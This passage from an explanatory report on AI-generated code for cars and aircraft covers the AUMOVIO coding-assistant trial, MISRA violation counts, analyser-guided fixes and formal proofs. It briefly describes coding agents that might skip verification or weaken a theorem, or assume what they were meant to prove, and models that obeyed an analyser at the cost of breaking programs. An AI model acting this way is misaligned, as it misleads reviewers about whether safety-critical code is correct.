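| FAA roadmap | Published plan, not a rule | AI in aircraft, with a shorter part on AI in engineering work |
| EASA's trustworthiness specifications | Proposal, November 2025 | AI inside aviation systems |
| EASA's third concept paper | Draft guidance, June 2026 | AI inside aviation systems |
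| ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation industry standard | In June 2026, planned for the end of the year | AI inside aviation systems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | AI inside road vehicles |
| ISO 22440 | Draft in June 2026 | AI and functional safety, including AI tools |

### A trial at a car-parts supplier

In October 2026 Zinovyeva and colleagues reported on an AI assistant for engineers at AUMOVIO, a German maker of car electronics. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon Web Services, which also hosted the models. The assistant had separate tools for generating a function, editing it and verifying it against coding rules.

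The researchers collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, along with the requirements and diagrams each had to satisfy. They held back 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and had language models write new versions of these. They counted rule violations in both the new versions and the originals. The rules drew on MISRA, a set of guidelines that ban error-prone uses of C and C++, and on AUTOSAR, a standard that includes an architecture for car software. AUMOVIO's engineers chose the patterns they considered most important.

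These are the average violations per function:

| Who wrote the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B, not retrained | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on AUMOVIO's code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Same, with near-duplicates removed from the training code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
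| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |

Every model's code broke fewer C rules than the engineers' code, which was already in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the models wrote better C. A typical rule requires a function to check that a pointer is not null before using it. The models added such checks almost everywhere. Engineers often left them out because they knew the calling function had already made the check, but the checkers counted these omissions as violations because they search for patterns in the text of one function at a time.

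The C++ rules depend more on the company's own conventions, and there the engineers had the fewest coding violations.

The experiment also favoured the models because their prompts contained the rules, with examples, and the checkers scored the code by the same rules. When the researchers trained Qwen on the engineers' code with near-duplicates removed, its C scores got worse and its C++ scores got better, which brought it closer to the engineers on both coding measures. One would expect this if the checkers mostly measure style. Nobody compiled or tested the generated functions, or checked whether they met their requirements.

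Unnecessary checks in a car's software take up memory, and their extra branches make it harder to work out the longest time a function could take. They can also complicate the coverage evidence. If no caller ever passes a null pointer, no ordinary requirement-based test will reach the code that handles one, and someone has to justify the gap.

Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Four used it daily and four rarely. Six of the nine said its code followed the rules always or most of the time, but only one said "always", so they did not trust it blindly despite the good scores. The researchers report that the verification tool was the most used, but it received 4 of 10 selections in a survey, against 3 for each of the other tools, which is too small a difference to mean much. Developers also ran the tool on code that people had written, which is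 more informative because they could not have done this with an assistant that checked only its own output.

In most coding agents, the model decides when to run a check. Zinovyeva and colleagues kept that option but also let developers run the verification tool themselves, at any time and on any code, without relying on the model to do so. They argue that a check the agent can skip is not reliable, and that the model that wrote a function is a poor judge of whether it needs a closer look. Letting developers start the check does not improve the check itself. The researchers recommend established analysis tools for production use because their own patterns cannot follow data through a program.

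### Counting MISRA violations

An earlier comparison shows how little a count of violations can reveal. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, short numbers that reveal whether data changed in transit. The prompt demanded full compliance with MISRA C++. A standard analysis tool then checked the programs against the 2008 edition of the rules:

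| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations did not even compile. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 16 were on two lines of example code for trying out the functions. The calculation itself broke one mandatory rule, in this line:

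```cpp
return static_cast<std::uint16_t>((sum2 << 8U) | sum1);
```

C++ converts the 16-bit number `sum2` to a larger type before shifting it eight places to the left, and the rule requires the programmer to convert the result back immediately. Without that conversion, extra bits can unexpectedly remain in the result. That cannot happen here because `sum2` never exceeds 254, and 254 × 256 is 65,024, which fits in 16 bits. ChatGPT corrected the line after Umer showed it the rule.

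Each chatbot wrote one program, and all five models are now old, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The AUMOVIO results are newer, but they measure how closely code resembles selected patterns and do not establish MISRA compliance either.

A team could run an analyser and have the model fix whatever it finds, as Umer did by hand. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (November 2026) tested this approach with security rules instead of MISRA. The models tended to follow the analyser even when the task required the behaviour that a rule flagged, which broke the program. This happened even when the prompt told them to put the specification first, although DeepSeek-V4.1-flash often did not follow one such rule. The analysers also missed many insecure programs, flagging only about 5 percent of them on one set of tasks. The team therefore has to rerun the functional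 tests after an agent fixes rule violations, and a person should be able to approve a justified exception to a rule.

### What a proof can replace

A mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence than either tests or coding rules. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers the use of such proofs in aircraft software. Aerospace Testing International gives the example of division by zero, which testing can detect but a proof can rule out entirely.

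For the fuel pump, trying to prove that the code matches "(A and B) or C" would expose the misplaced brackets, because the proof must cover all eight combinations. Eight tests would also expose them, but a function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to test. If a computer has checked a proof that covers them all, nobody needs to read the code to confirm the proven property.

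The proof may also have limits. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes how engineers used the program checker ESBMC on collision-avoidance code. They marked the inputs as unknown values so that the checker considered every possible input. The checker used bounded model checking, which typically follows loops only up to a set number of repetitions. A similar check of the Patriot's clock for 1,000 ticks would have covered only 100 seconds and found an error of less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

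A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification. Someone still has to decide whether the specification fits the real system. If the pump feeds an aircraft's only engine, stopping it at the first sign of smoke during take-off could be worse than letting it run, especially if the smoke detector gives false alarms. The code could have a valid proof and perfect MC/DC results and still have this flaw, which only someone who knows the aircraft would notice.

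Other gaps come from the assumptions behind the proof:

- **Timing:** a proof that the pump stops may not cover how soon. If the program takes 80 milliseconds to respond and the valve has to close within 50, the pump stops too late.
- **Arithmetic:** a proof that treats numbers as exact would have accepted the Patriot's clock, because multiplying a count of tenths by one tenth is correct on paper.
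- **Hardware:** the proof assumes that the sensors report the truth and the memory keeps its contents. On the Therac-25, no separate circuit protected the patient when the software was wrong.

Another assumption is that the compiler translates source code correctly. If it doesn't, a proof about the source code is of little use. A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. This proof can spare reviewers from comparing machine code with source code line by line. By 2026, coding agents had written two verified compilers, whose defects were fixed by repair agents, as described earlier.

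The defects in those compilers could have occurred even if the proofs were correct. A proof may not cover some of a compiler's steps, such as reading the program text or producing a file that the machine can run. The theorem may also be weaker than its readers assume.

When an AI-written program comes with a proof, the expert reads the theorem rather than the code. The theorem and its assumptions may fill a page or two, while the proof runs to thousands of lines that a computer can check. The reviewer needs to confirm that the agent has not weakened the theorem or assumed what it was supposed to prove. It also helps to try the specification on a few cases with known answers, such as smoke with normal pressure.

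Many programs have no formal specification to verify the code against. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that large systems usually lack formal specifications and that engineers are reluctant to write them. An agent can draft a specification from an English description, but it may misread the description, just as it might when writing the code.

*ESBMC* reports that turning a proof into evidence for certification still takes considerable expert effort. A team that relies on the checker's verdict without checking it independently has to qualify the checker, and may have to requalify it whenever a new release changes what the checker can do.
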